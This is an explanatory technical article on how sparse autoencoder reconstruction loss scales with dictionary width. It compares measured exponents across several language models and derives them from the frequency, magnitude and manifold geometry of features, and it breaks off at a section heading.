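# Theories that derive sparse autoencoder scaling exponents from the frequency and geometry of features

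## Sparse autoencoders and the power laws their loss follows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break down the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces an activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is a list of numbers, 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, one that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in 2024 responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

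A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors with some error, which falls roughly as a power law as the dictionary grows. Several theories try to derive the exponent of that power law from assumptions about how often each feature occurs in the activations, whether it lies along a line or fills a curved surface, and whether features form hierarchies. Researchers cannot list the features of a large language model, but with enough computing time they can measure the error curve, and a correct theory would let them use it as evidence about the features.

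### From activation vectors to latents

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applies SAEs to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, states the two hypotheses that motivate the method. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each meaningful property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can hold more features than its vectors have dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions almost at right angles to one another. This works as long as few features are present at once, since the small overlaps between directions would otherwise add up.

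If both hypotheses hold, an SAE is a way of searching for the directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into $N$ new numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

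where training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The number of latents, $N$, is the width of the autoencoder. A latent is a unit of the measuring tool and a feature is a property that the network represents, so the two need not pair off. Several latents can share one feature, and a rare feature may get no latent at all.

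Training the standard version minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. It pushes most latents to zero on any one input, but it also shrinks the latents that should be active. The number of latents that stay active is the sparsity $k$ (many papers write L0). The L1 penalty does not set $k$ directly, so experimenters have to search for the $\lambda$ that produces the $k$ they want.

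Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a different rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the squared error. This makes scaling easier to study, because the experimenter can hold $k$ fixed while varying $N$.

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation. A normalised error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no improvement over predicting the average. Other papers report essentially the same quantity as the fraction of variance unexplained, or report 1 minus that fraction as explained variance.

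### Power laws in loss and in frequency

A loss $L$ follows a power law in the width $N$ if $L = A N^{-a}$ for some constants $A$ and $a$, where $a$ is the width exponent. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log A - a \log N$, so the curve is a straight line of slope $-a$ on a log-log plot. Doubling the width multiplies the loss by $2^{-a}$, whether the autoencoder grows from one thousand latents to two thousand or from one million to two million.

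Measured curves often bend away from the straight line and flatten at large widths. The usual remedy is to add a constant, the floor $B$:

$$L = A N^{-a} + B$$

Only the first term, the reducible loss, is then a power law, and $a$ describes only that term.

Theories of SAE scaling use a second power law, which describes how often features occur. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-s}$, the features follow a rank-frequency law, also known as Zipf's law. With $s = 1$, the second feature is half as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. A larger $s$ makes rare features rarer. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume a law of this kind for the features in activations and write the exponent $s$ as $1 + \alpha$.

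The loss of language models also falls as a power law with model size. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes the mainstream explanation, which is that the things to be learned have power-law frequencies or importances and a model learns the common ones first. The paper itself favours a rival view, in which generic mechanisms fix the exponent regardless of the data. Most of the SAE theories apply the mainstream explanation to autoencoders, with latents in place of model parameters.

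### The curve for GPT-4

The best-known curve comes from GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on its residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, at a point five sixths of the way through the network. They varied $N$ over values of the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand and $k$ from 32 to 512, and fitted a single formula to the normalised errors:

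$$L(N,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln N \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln N} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

The first exponential, with four of the six constants, is the reducible loss. The second is the floor, which depends on $k$ but not on $N$. The formula holds only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

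To read off the width exponent, hold $k$ fixed and collect the terms that contain $\ln N$. They combine to $N^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)}$, so

$$a = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

Nearly all of the exponent comes from the term that involves $k$. Each doubling of $k$ adds about 0.03 to it.

| Active latents $k$ | Width exponent $a$ | Floor $B$ | Reducible loss removed by doubling $N$ | Growth in $N$ needed to halve the reducible loss |
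|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 11% | 71 times |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 12% | 46 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 14% | 23 times |

The exponent of 0.18 in the middle row means that doubling the width multiplies the reducible loss by $2^{-0.18}$, about 0.88. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the width by $2^{1/a}$, which is 46 for the unrounded exponent of 0.181. Cutting it to a tenth would require multiplying the width by more than 300,000.

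The floor further reduces the practical benefit of adding latents. For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and $k = 50$, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.20 and a floor of 0.19, for a total of 0.39. Increasing the number of latents to six million halves the reducible loss but lowers the total only to 0.29.

### Training to convergence and training on a budget

There are two ways to draw a scaling curve for autoencoders, and their exponents mean different things. The first is to train every width until its loss stops improving, which produces the kind of curve the formula above describes. The second is to fix an amount of computation and find the lowest loss that any combination of width and training length can reach, even if the loss is still improving when training ends. In the conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues give a fit of the second kind for GPT-4, $L = 0.09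 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, where $C$ is the computation as a fraction of the amount OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4.

The exponent of 0.084 is smaller than any in the table partly because training compute grows faster than width. Wider autoencoders need more tokens to converge, and for GPT-4 the number rose roughly as $N^{0.65}$. Compute per token is roughly proportional to $N$, so training to convergence takes compute that grows roughly as $N^{1.65}$. A width exponent of 0.18 would therefore correspond to a compute exponent of about 0.11. OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents, and the team did not have enough compute to train it to convergence.

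The two fits also give different floors for the loss. The budget curve levels off at 0.09, while the converged curves level off between 0.16 and 0.20 for every $k$ in the fitted range. Both floors are extrapolations, and if the sparsities were comparable, at least one is a poor estimate of the true limit, because an autoencoder that stops training early cannot end up better than the best converged one of the same sparsity.

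The theories concern the converged curve, the lowest error achievable with $N$ latents regardless of training length. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, for instance, look for the division of $N$ latents among features that minimizes expected loss.

That limits the use of Anthropic's results here. Templeton and colleagues first swept over widths and training lengths to find the best allocation of a given compute budget. They then trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. At the best allocation for each budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and number of training steps also grew approximately as power laws in compute, with width growing somewhat faster.

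*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports no exponents, and the loss it tracks adds the L1 penalty to the squared error, so $k$ was not held fixed. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so its nominal width overstates the number of latents in use. The results confirm on a second company's model that larger autoencoders improve in a regular way, but they are not enough to distinguish between theories of the width exponent.

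### Exponents for other models

Gao and colleagues estimate a width exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. Three studies from 2026 give figures for other language models.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analyses autoencoders that Google had released for its Gemma 2 models. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which switches a latent on when it passes a learned threshold. For the three layers of Gemma 2 2B that had autoencoders of enough different widths, the paper fits the curve both with and without a floor.

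In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,000 to 128,000 latents on layer 15 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B. Their encoder keeps $k$ at an average of 32 over a batch of tokens. They wanted to know how much distinct training data an autoencoder needs, so their formula for explained variance has one term for width and another for data. The formula's ceiling of 0.76 corresponds to a floor of 0.24 in normalised error.

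The third study, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs, on the open model Qwen3-8B. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructs the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from their inputs, and a latent at one layer can contribute to all later ones. The transcoders had between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer, with an average of 10 active per layer, and the study fitted a plain power law.

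| Source | Model | Active latents | $a$ with a floor | Slope without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.09 (at $N$ = 131,072, from the formula) |
| Zaher and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, three layers | 50 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 0.49 | 0.10 (from their published values) |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, transcoder | 10 per layer | not fitted | 0.16 |

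The right-hand column is fairly uniform, given how much the studies differ in model, activation rule and training. The column for fits with a floor spans a factor of almost three. Much of that spread may come from the fitting. When a curve has a floor, the slope of the total loss on a log-log plot is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible:

$$a_{\text{observed}} = a \cdot \frac{A N^{-a}}{A N^{-a} + B}$$

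In the GPT-4 example above, about half of the loss is reducible, so an exponent of 0.18 appears as a slope of 0.09. For a given slope, a higher assumed floor implies a larger exponent.

The Llama measurements illustrate how much the assumed floor affects the exponent. With the largest training budget, the unexplained variance at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents was 0.347, 0.319, 0.297 and 0.280. Comparing the first and last values gives an exponent of 0.10 if the floor is zero, 0.15 if it is 0.10, 0.29 if it is 0.20, and 0.47 if it is 0.24. The GPT-4 formula gives a floor close to 0.20 at this sparsity, while Koriagin and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.24. Raising the floor by those four percentage points of variance increases the exponent by more than half.

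The curve bends, with its slope falling from 0.12 over the first doubling to 0.08 over the last. A floor would produce this bend, but so would slightly incomplete training of the widest autoencoders, which need the most data. The study also has only one training run per setting and no error bars. The Gemma autoencoders have a similar weakness, since Google trained different widths for different lengths of time.

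*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the six-constant form of the GPT-4 formula also accounts for at least 99% of the variation in loss for TopK autoencoders on every layer of three image-recognition models. However, six adjustable constants per layer make the formula flexible, so a close fit is better evidence for the shape of the loss surface than for the value of any one exponent. The exponent also varies with the layer, the activation rule and the size of the language model, so no single value applies to SAEs in general.

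### What a theory has to match

The exponents measured on language models are small, ranging from about 0.16 to 0.49 when the fit includes a loss floor and from about 0.1 to 0.26 when it doesn't. They are hard to reconcile with a theory in which the loss falls in proportion to $1/N$, or even to $1/\sqrt{N}$. While the floor remains uncertain, agreement to the second decimal place is weak evidence for a theory. Theories of the reducible loss should be compared with the exponents fitted with a floor, and theories of the whole loss with those fitted without one.

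The exponent also rises with $k$. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4, where the exponent goes from 0.16 at 32 active latents to 0.22 at 128. A derivation that doesn't include $k$ predicts the same exponent at every sparsity, so the rise needs another explanation, perhaps that autoencoders with different $k$ learn different sets of features.

Gao and colleagues also found that their fits were substantially better with a floor, a constant error that does not shrink as the autoencoder gets wider. They did not expect this, because a large enough autoencoder can rebuild any input, even with a single active latent, by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, so the error should eventually go to zero. Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on the least structured part, something close to random noise, falls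 so slowly with width that it looks constant over any range that is practical to test. On this account the floor is a second power law with an exponent near zero, and a theory that assumes a single population of well-behaved features leaves it out.

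## One latent per feature: deriving the exponent from power-law frequencies

The simplest theory assumes that each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. Feature $i$ is a single direction in activation space, present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs. One latent pointing in that direction reconstructs the feature perfectly and a second adds nothing, so the loss depends only on which features have a latent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works through this case before turning to curved features.

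### The derivation

If each feature has length 1 when present, a feature without a latent adds a squared error of 1 to every input that contains it, and a feature with a latent adds nothing. If the errors of different features simply add up, the expected loss is the summed frequency of all features without a latent.

With $N$ latents available, the loss is lowest when the $N$ most frequent features get one each. Any other choice passes over some feature $i$ in favour of a rarer feature $j$, and swapping the two lowers the loss by $p_i - p_j$. What remains is the tail mass beyond rank $N$. If $p_i = C\,i^{-s}$, an integral approximates the sum:

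$$L(N) = \sum_{i=N+1}^{\infty} C\,i^{-s} \;\approx\; C\int_N^\infty x^{-s}\,dx \;=\; \frac{C}{s-1}\,N^{-(s-1)}$$

The width exponent is therefore $a = s - 1$. It is smaller than $s$ because the tail holds many features. The $N$ features between rank $N$ and rank $2N$ each have a frequency of order $N^{-s}$, so together they contribute about $N \cdot N^{-s}$.

For GPT-4 at 50 active latents, the measured exponent of 0.18 requires $s = 1.18$. A feature at twice the rank of another would then be 44% as common, compared with 50% under Zipf's law ($s = 1$). Small differences in $s$ change the loss a lot, as the table shows for a pure power law over infinitely many features.

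| Frequency exponent $s$ | Width exponent $a$ | Share of feature occurrences beyond the 131,072 most frequent features | Growth in $N$ needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 29% | 1,024 times |
| 1.18 | 0.18 | 11% | 47 times |
| 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.2% | 4 times |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0005% | 2 times |

The power law cannot hold all the way up to the most common feature. No feature can be present on more than 100% of inputs, so $C$ is at most 1. With $s = 1.18$, the frequencies sum to at most 6.1, so inputs would have at most about six features on average. The GPT-4 autoencoders used between 32 and 512 latents per input, and their error kept falling as that number rose. The most common features must therefore follow a flatter curve. The derivation still holds, because the exponent depends only on frequencies beyond rank $N$.

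### What the sparsity penalty adds

The loss so far is pure reconstruction error. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty also pay for each active latent, so a feature with a latent costs roughly $\lambda$ per occurrence instead of zero. Writing $P$ for the sum of all the frequencies, which is the average number of features on an input, the loss becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \le N} p_i + \sum_{i > N} p_i \;=\; \lambda P + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i$$

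The penalty adds a constant, $\lambda P$, and shrinks the coefficient of the power law. The exponent stays at $s - 1$.

$\lambda$ slightly overestimates the loss under an L1 penalty. Minimising $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives an activation of $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true value of 1, and a loss of $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. Of this loss, $\lambda^2/4$ is reconstruction error, so an L1 autoencoder would show a small floor even on a plot of squared error alone. TopK autoencoders have no penalty, so the floor in the GPT-4 curves must have another cause.

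### Hutter's learning curves

The idea comes from work on how error falls with the amount of training data. For large neural networks it often falls as $n^{-\beta}$ in the number of examples $n$, with $\beta$ below 1/2, while models with a fixed number of parameters typically give 1/2 or 1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model that produces small exponents. Each example is one item from an endless list, such as a word, and carries a label that depends only on the item. The learner memorises every label it meets and fails only on new items. Its expected error is the probability that the next item is new:

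$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

If $p_i \propto i^{-s}$, then after $n$ draws an item with probability much higher than $1/n$ has almost certainly appeared, and one with probability much lower than $1/n$ almost certainly has not. The boundary is near rank $n^{1/s}$. The total probability of the items beyond that rank is proportional to $(n^{1/s})^{-(s-1)} = n^{-(s-1)/s}$, so $\beta = (s-1)/s$.

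This is the autoencoder's tail sum with a different cutoff. Each added latent covers one more feature, however rare, but rarer items take more examples to encounter. With $s = 1.18$, the exponent would be 0.15 for data and 0.18 for width. Hutter confirmed the formula numerically for $s = 2$ and $s = 1.1$. He also showed that the result depends on the distribution, since the error is proportional to $1/n$ when frequencies fall exponentially with rank.

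The model does not include the size of the learner, and Hutter calls it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that the same formula had also appeared independently in a theory of human activity, based on data from debugging, assembly and repair work.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to network size. They conjecture that a language model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces called quanta, such as facts or skills like continuing a numerical sequence. They also propose that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that the best networks acquire the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law.

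Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from $b_0$ to $b_1$ on the tokens that need it. A network that has learned the $n$ most frequent quanta then has a loss of $b_1$ plus $(b_0 - b_1)$ times the tail mass. This loss approaches $b_1$ as $n^{-(s-1)}$. If all quanta take up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with network size with the same exponent. For data, Michaud and colleagues recover Hutter's exponent of $(s-1)/s$, except that a quantum needs some threshold number of examples instead of one.

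They first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks and $s = 1.4$. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results matched the formula only approximately. When the team varied $s$, the exponent for network size was below $s - 1$ for small values of $s - 1$ and above it for large ones.

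The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family of open models, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies $s = 1.083$. To estimate $s$ directly, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, the change in the network's weights that would most improve each prediction. The sizes of the groups fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and count this as rough agreement. But on the artificial task, where $s$ was set to 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1, an error of 0.3, which is too large for the method to confirm an exponent of 0.083.

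They also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. If quanta exist, most tokens must then depend on more than one, although the derivation assumes that each token depends on only one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent in parameters but usually predicts too low an exponent in training steps.

None of this explains why the frequencies should follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes an explanation based on percolation theory, which studies how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters. At a critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law. If each cluster is a separate thing to learn, data with six or more dimensions gives $s = 2$. When clusters are easy to learn, the loss falls as $1/N$. An autoencoder whose features followed this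 distribution would have $a = 1$, at least twice any exponent measured on a language model. Brill also covers clusters that take many units to learn, and the theory of curved features builds on that part of the model.

### From quanta to features

The argument suits autoencoders better than language models in one respect. Nobody knows how many parameters a quantum takes up, so relating the number of quanta to network size requires an extra assumption. In the autoencoder theory, each feature takes exactly one latent, so an autoencoder with $N$ latents learns $N$ features.

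With one quantum per token, the frequencies sum to 1. But many features are present on the same input, so feature frequencies sum to the average number of features per input. This changes the coefficient of the power law but not the exponent. Because several features can be present at once, the theory also needs a rule for combining their errors.

Quanta are also things a network has learned to do, while features are directions in the activations of a finished network, so the two might follow different frequency laws. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* suggests, as a "highly speculative" idea, that they are the same. If so, the parameter exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 measured in two well-known studies of language models would put $s$ for features between 1.07 and 1.34. Most measured width exponents fall within the corresponding range, but that range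 is so wide that this is a weak test.

### When errors do not add up

The total squared error is exactly the sum of the squared errors for the separate features when each latent responds to a single feature, its decoder direction lies along that feature, and the directions of different features are at right angles. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

The right angles cannot be exact if, as the superposition hypothesis holds, there are more features than dimensions. When the directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ of two missing features overlap, the expected squared error gains an extra term,

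$$2\,(w_i \cdot w_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the autoencoder's offset has absorbed the average activation. The covariance is zero if the two features occur independently. Overlap alone therefore leaves the summed error of the missing features unchanged. The sum fails when features overlap and also tend to occur together, as a feature for French text and one for French place names might.

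The assumption that each latent responds to a single feature also fails. In feature absorption, a latent for a general property does not activate on some inputs that have the property, because a latent for a more specific property activates and represents both properties. The paper on feature manifolds acknowledges both problems but keeps the assumptions for convenience.

These failures change the exponent only if they affect rare features more, or less, than common ones. If every feature contributed 30% more loss than the theory assumes, the whole curve would shift but its slope would stay the same. Even a mild systematic trend with rank would change the slope. Michaud and colleagues work out a case in which a missing quantum adds a loss of $-\log p_i$, which is larger for rarer quanta. The loss then falls as $N^{-(s-1)}$ multiplied by a factor that grows with $\log N$. With $s = 1.18$ and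 $N$ = 131,072, the slope on a log-log plot would be 0.13 instead of 0.18, and someone who applied $a = s - 1$ to that slope would underestimate $s$.

### Why $s$ must exceed 1

If $s$ is 1 or less, the frequencies of an infinite list of features add up to infinity, so infinitely many features would be active on the average input. This matters in practice because word frequencies have $s$ close to 1, as Hutter notes, and the firing frequencies of latents in some real autoencoders fall even more slowly.

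A finite list removes the infinity. With $M$ features in total, the integral stops at $M$:

$$L(N) \approx \frac{C}{s-1}\left(N^{-(s-1)} - M^{-(s-1)}\right) \quad (s \neq 1), \qquad L(N) \approx C \ln\frac{M}{N} \quad (s = 1)$$

For $s > 1$, the finite number of features $M$ adds a negative floor, meaning a constant subtracted from the power law. The loss reaches zero when every feature has a latent, so the log-log curve steepens as $N$ approaches $M$. For $s \le 1$, it steepens throughout.

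With $s = 1$ and ten million features, the slope between 16,384 and 131,072 latents would rise from 0.17 over the first doubling to 0.21 over the last. Either value alone would be plausible as a measured width exponent. But in measured curves such as the one for Llama-3.1 8B, the slope falls as $N$ grows. A finite list with $s \le 1$ could fit such a curve only with a positive floor, and the theory provides none for autoencoders without a sparsity penalty.

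### Frequency is only half of the exponent

The assumption of equal magnitudes matters most, because squared error depends on how strongly a feature is present as well as how often. If feature $i$ has an average squared magnitude of $m_i^2$ when present, leaving it without a latent adds $p_i m_i^2$ to the expected squared error. A feature that occurs half as often but with twice the magnitude therefore adds twice as much error.

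Suppose that squared magnitude also follows a power law in rank, $m_i^2 \propto i^{-t}$. The cost of a missing feature is then proportional to $i^{-(s+t)}$, and the same integral as before gives

$$a = s + t - 1$$

A width exponent of 0.18 fits $s = 1.18$ with equal magnitudes ($t = 0$). It fits equally well with $s = 0.90$ and $t = 0.28$, where rare features are weaker, or with $s = 1.50$ and $t = -0.32$, where they are stronger. The scaling curve therefore determines only $s + t$. The convergence condition becomes $s + t > 1$, so $s$ can be below 1 if rare features are weak enough. In that case, the list of features must be finite for the average input to contain a finite number of them.

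Magnitudes change the exponent only if they trend with rank. If they vary widely but independently of frequency, the best autoencoder ranks features by $p_i m_i^2$ instead of $p_i$. The sorted values of $p_i m_i^2$ still fall with exponent $s$, as long as very large magnitudes are uncommon.

Earlier models of neural scaling also based the exponent on variance. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) describe data without sparsity, in which every hidden component is active on every input and the variance of the $i$-th component falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. They fit a linear model to $N$ random combinations of the components using $T$ examples, and find a loss proportional to $(1/N + 1/T)^{\alpha}$. Components that are always active correspond to $s = 0$ and $t = 1 + \alpha$, so $s + t - 1$ gives $\alpha$, the exponent they found. Maloney and colleagues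 also found variances of roughly this form in photographs and in GPT-2's embeddings of Wikipedia text.

There is some reason to expect such a law inside networks as well. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function preserves the variance exponent, apart from logarithmic factors. However, these variances cannot replace a list of features, because they belong to perpendicular directions, of which Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 per layer, whereas the theory of autoencoders concerns a much larger number of overlapping directions.

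Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, combine the two kinds of model by giving frequency and magnitude separate exponents. In the notation used here, component $j$ is active with probability $j^{-s}$ and has squared magnitude $j^{-t}$ when active. The learner again fits a linear model to $N$ random combinations. When data is plentiful, its loss falls as $N^{-(s+t-1)}$, which matches the formula above. When parameters are plentiful and $s > 1$, the loss falls with the number of examples $D$ as $D^{-(s+t-1)/s}$, because the learner cannot estimate components that never appeared in training. Setting $t = 0$ gives Hutter's exponent.

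Simulations with $s = 2$ and $t = 1.3$ matched the predicted exponents of 2.3 for parameters and 1.15 for data. When Sous and Winer added a nonlinear activation function, the parameter exponent dropped to about 1.5 and the data exponent was about 1.2. The parameter exponent was still larger than the data exponent, but it no longer matched the formula. Their learner predicts a target from random combinations and does not select which features to represent, so the result supports the $s + t - 1$ calculation but does not test it on autoencoders.

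The distinction between frequency and magnitude also affects how much data an autoencoder needs. The number of tokens needed to see the $N$-th feature a fixed number of times is proportional to $N^s$, regardless of the feature's magnitude. For $s = 1.18$, this grows faster than $N$. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the tokens needed for convergence grew only as $N^{0.65}$. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would shrink towards zero. The two growth rates are compatible if even the rarest features those autoencoders could learn occurred often enough in training that data was not yet the constraint.

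### The missing role of $k$

Neither $a = s - 1$ nor $a = s + t - 1$ contains $k$, so neither can explain why GPT-4's exponent rises with $k$. To match it, $s + t$ would have to be 1.16 at 32 active latents and 1.22 at 128, but the frequencies and magnitudes of features are properties of GPT-4, not of the autoencoder.

The dependence on $k$ also appears outside GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports width exponents for autoencoders trained on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of abstracts from astronomy and machine-learning papers. The exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 and rose with $k$.

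The derivation assumes that each latent is active whenever its feature is present. A TopK autoencoder can activate only $k$ latents per input, so when more than $k$ of the features present have latents, it has to drop some. If all magnitudes are equal, adding another latent then does not reduce the error on that input. Wider autoencoders reach this limit more often because more of the features on each input have latents. A small $k$ should therefore make the curve flatter and leave an error that more latents cannot remove. Both effects match the direction of the GPT-4 fits, where the exponent rises with $k$ and the floor falls. Predicting the size of these effects would also require knowing how the number of features varies between inputs, which the exponents $s$ and $t$ do not determine.

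## Features with several dimensions: how latents are shared out between manifolds

A feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength needs only one latent. But language models also represent many properties, such as date, temperature and colour, that take a range of values. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of Llama-3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one such value. Days of the week lay around a circle, years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. A feature whose values fill a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. Its intrinsic dimension $d$ is the number of independent directions in which a point on it can move. A circle has $d = 1$, even though it lies in a two-dimensional plane.

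An autoencoder can use few or many latents to represent a manifold. The theory must therefore predict how many latents each feature gets, and this allocation can change the width exponent.

### Why one manifold can use many latents

Four latents can exactly reconstruct points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, if two point left and right and two point up and down. Each axis needs two because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement capture, since a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. The alternative is tiling, where each latent responds only to its own patch of the manifold.

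Capturing almost any point on the circle requires two active latents. If the autoencoder can activate only one, it reconstructs each point along the direction of the nearest latent, and the error depends on the angle between the point and that direction. Doubling the number of latents halves the typical angle and cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

Tiling also lowers the loss when two latents can be active but an L1 penalty applies to the sum of their activations. Two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly, and the sum of their activations shrinks as they get closer together.

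| Latents on the circle | Arc per latent | Mean squared error, one latent active | Mean sum of activations, two latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 1.006 |

With $n$ latents, the error in the third column is roughly $3.3/n^2$, and so is the amount by which the fourth column exceeds 1.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on this circle. Wider autoencoders covered it with latents that fired on narrower arcs. Total loss improved only slightly, but it kept improving until the circle held dozens of latents. An autoencoder trained on a language model has a fixed number of latents, so each one it uses to refine a common manifold is unavailable for rarer features. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of capture and tiling in the autoencoders they trained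 on Llama-3.1 8B.

### Where the tiling exponent comes from

The loss on a manifold with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, where the tiling exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly the loss falls as latents are added. A geometric argument links $\beta$ to the manifold's intrinsic dimension $d$. If $n$ equal patches cover the manifold, each has a side proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, because halving the side takes $2^d$ times as many patches.

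If the approximation is constant within each patch, its error is proportional to the patch's side length, so the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. If the approximation can vary linearly within the patch, like a flat tile laid on a curved surface, the error is proportional to the square of the side length, so the squared error falls as $n^{-4/d}$.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) uses this argument to explain why a neural network's loss is a power law in its number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that a network maps its data onto a manifold of low dimension $d$ and uses extra parameters to cut the manifold into smaller pieces. The exponent is then $c/d$, where $c$ depends on the kind of approximation. Networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions, so $c = 4$.

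Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The exponents agreed well with $4/d$ when they measured $d$ from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors. The agreement was worse for GPT-type language models, whose exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. They count this as consistent with their theory, which gives only a lower bound on the exponent because a function with some simple structure can be easier to approximate than its dimension suggests.

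For an autoencoder, $c$ should depend on how many latents are active on the manifold at once. One active latent per patch corresponds to $c = 2$. When $d + 1$ neighbouring latents are active, their combinations include a flat piece close to the manifold. Zaher and colleagues point out that a curved manifold departs from its tangent plane in proportion to the square of the distance, which corresponds to $c = 4$. A $\beta$ of 0.18, the width exponent measured for GPT-4, would require a manifold of about 11 dimensions if $c = 2$ and 22 if $c = 4$.

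These values are only a rough guide. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions, where even $2/d$ would give at least 0.25.

### Dividing a fixed number of latents

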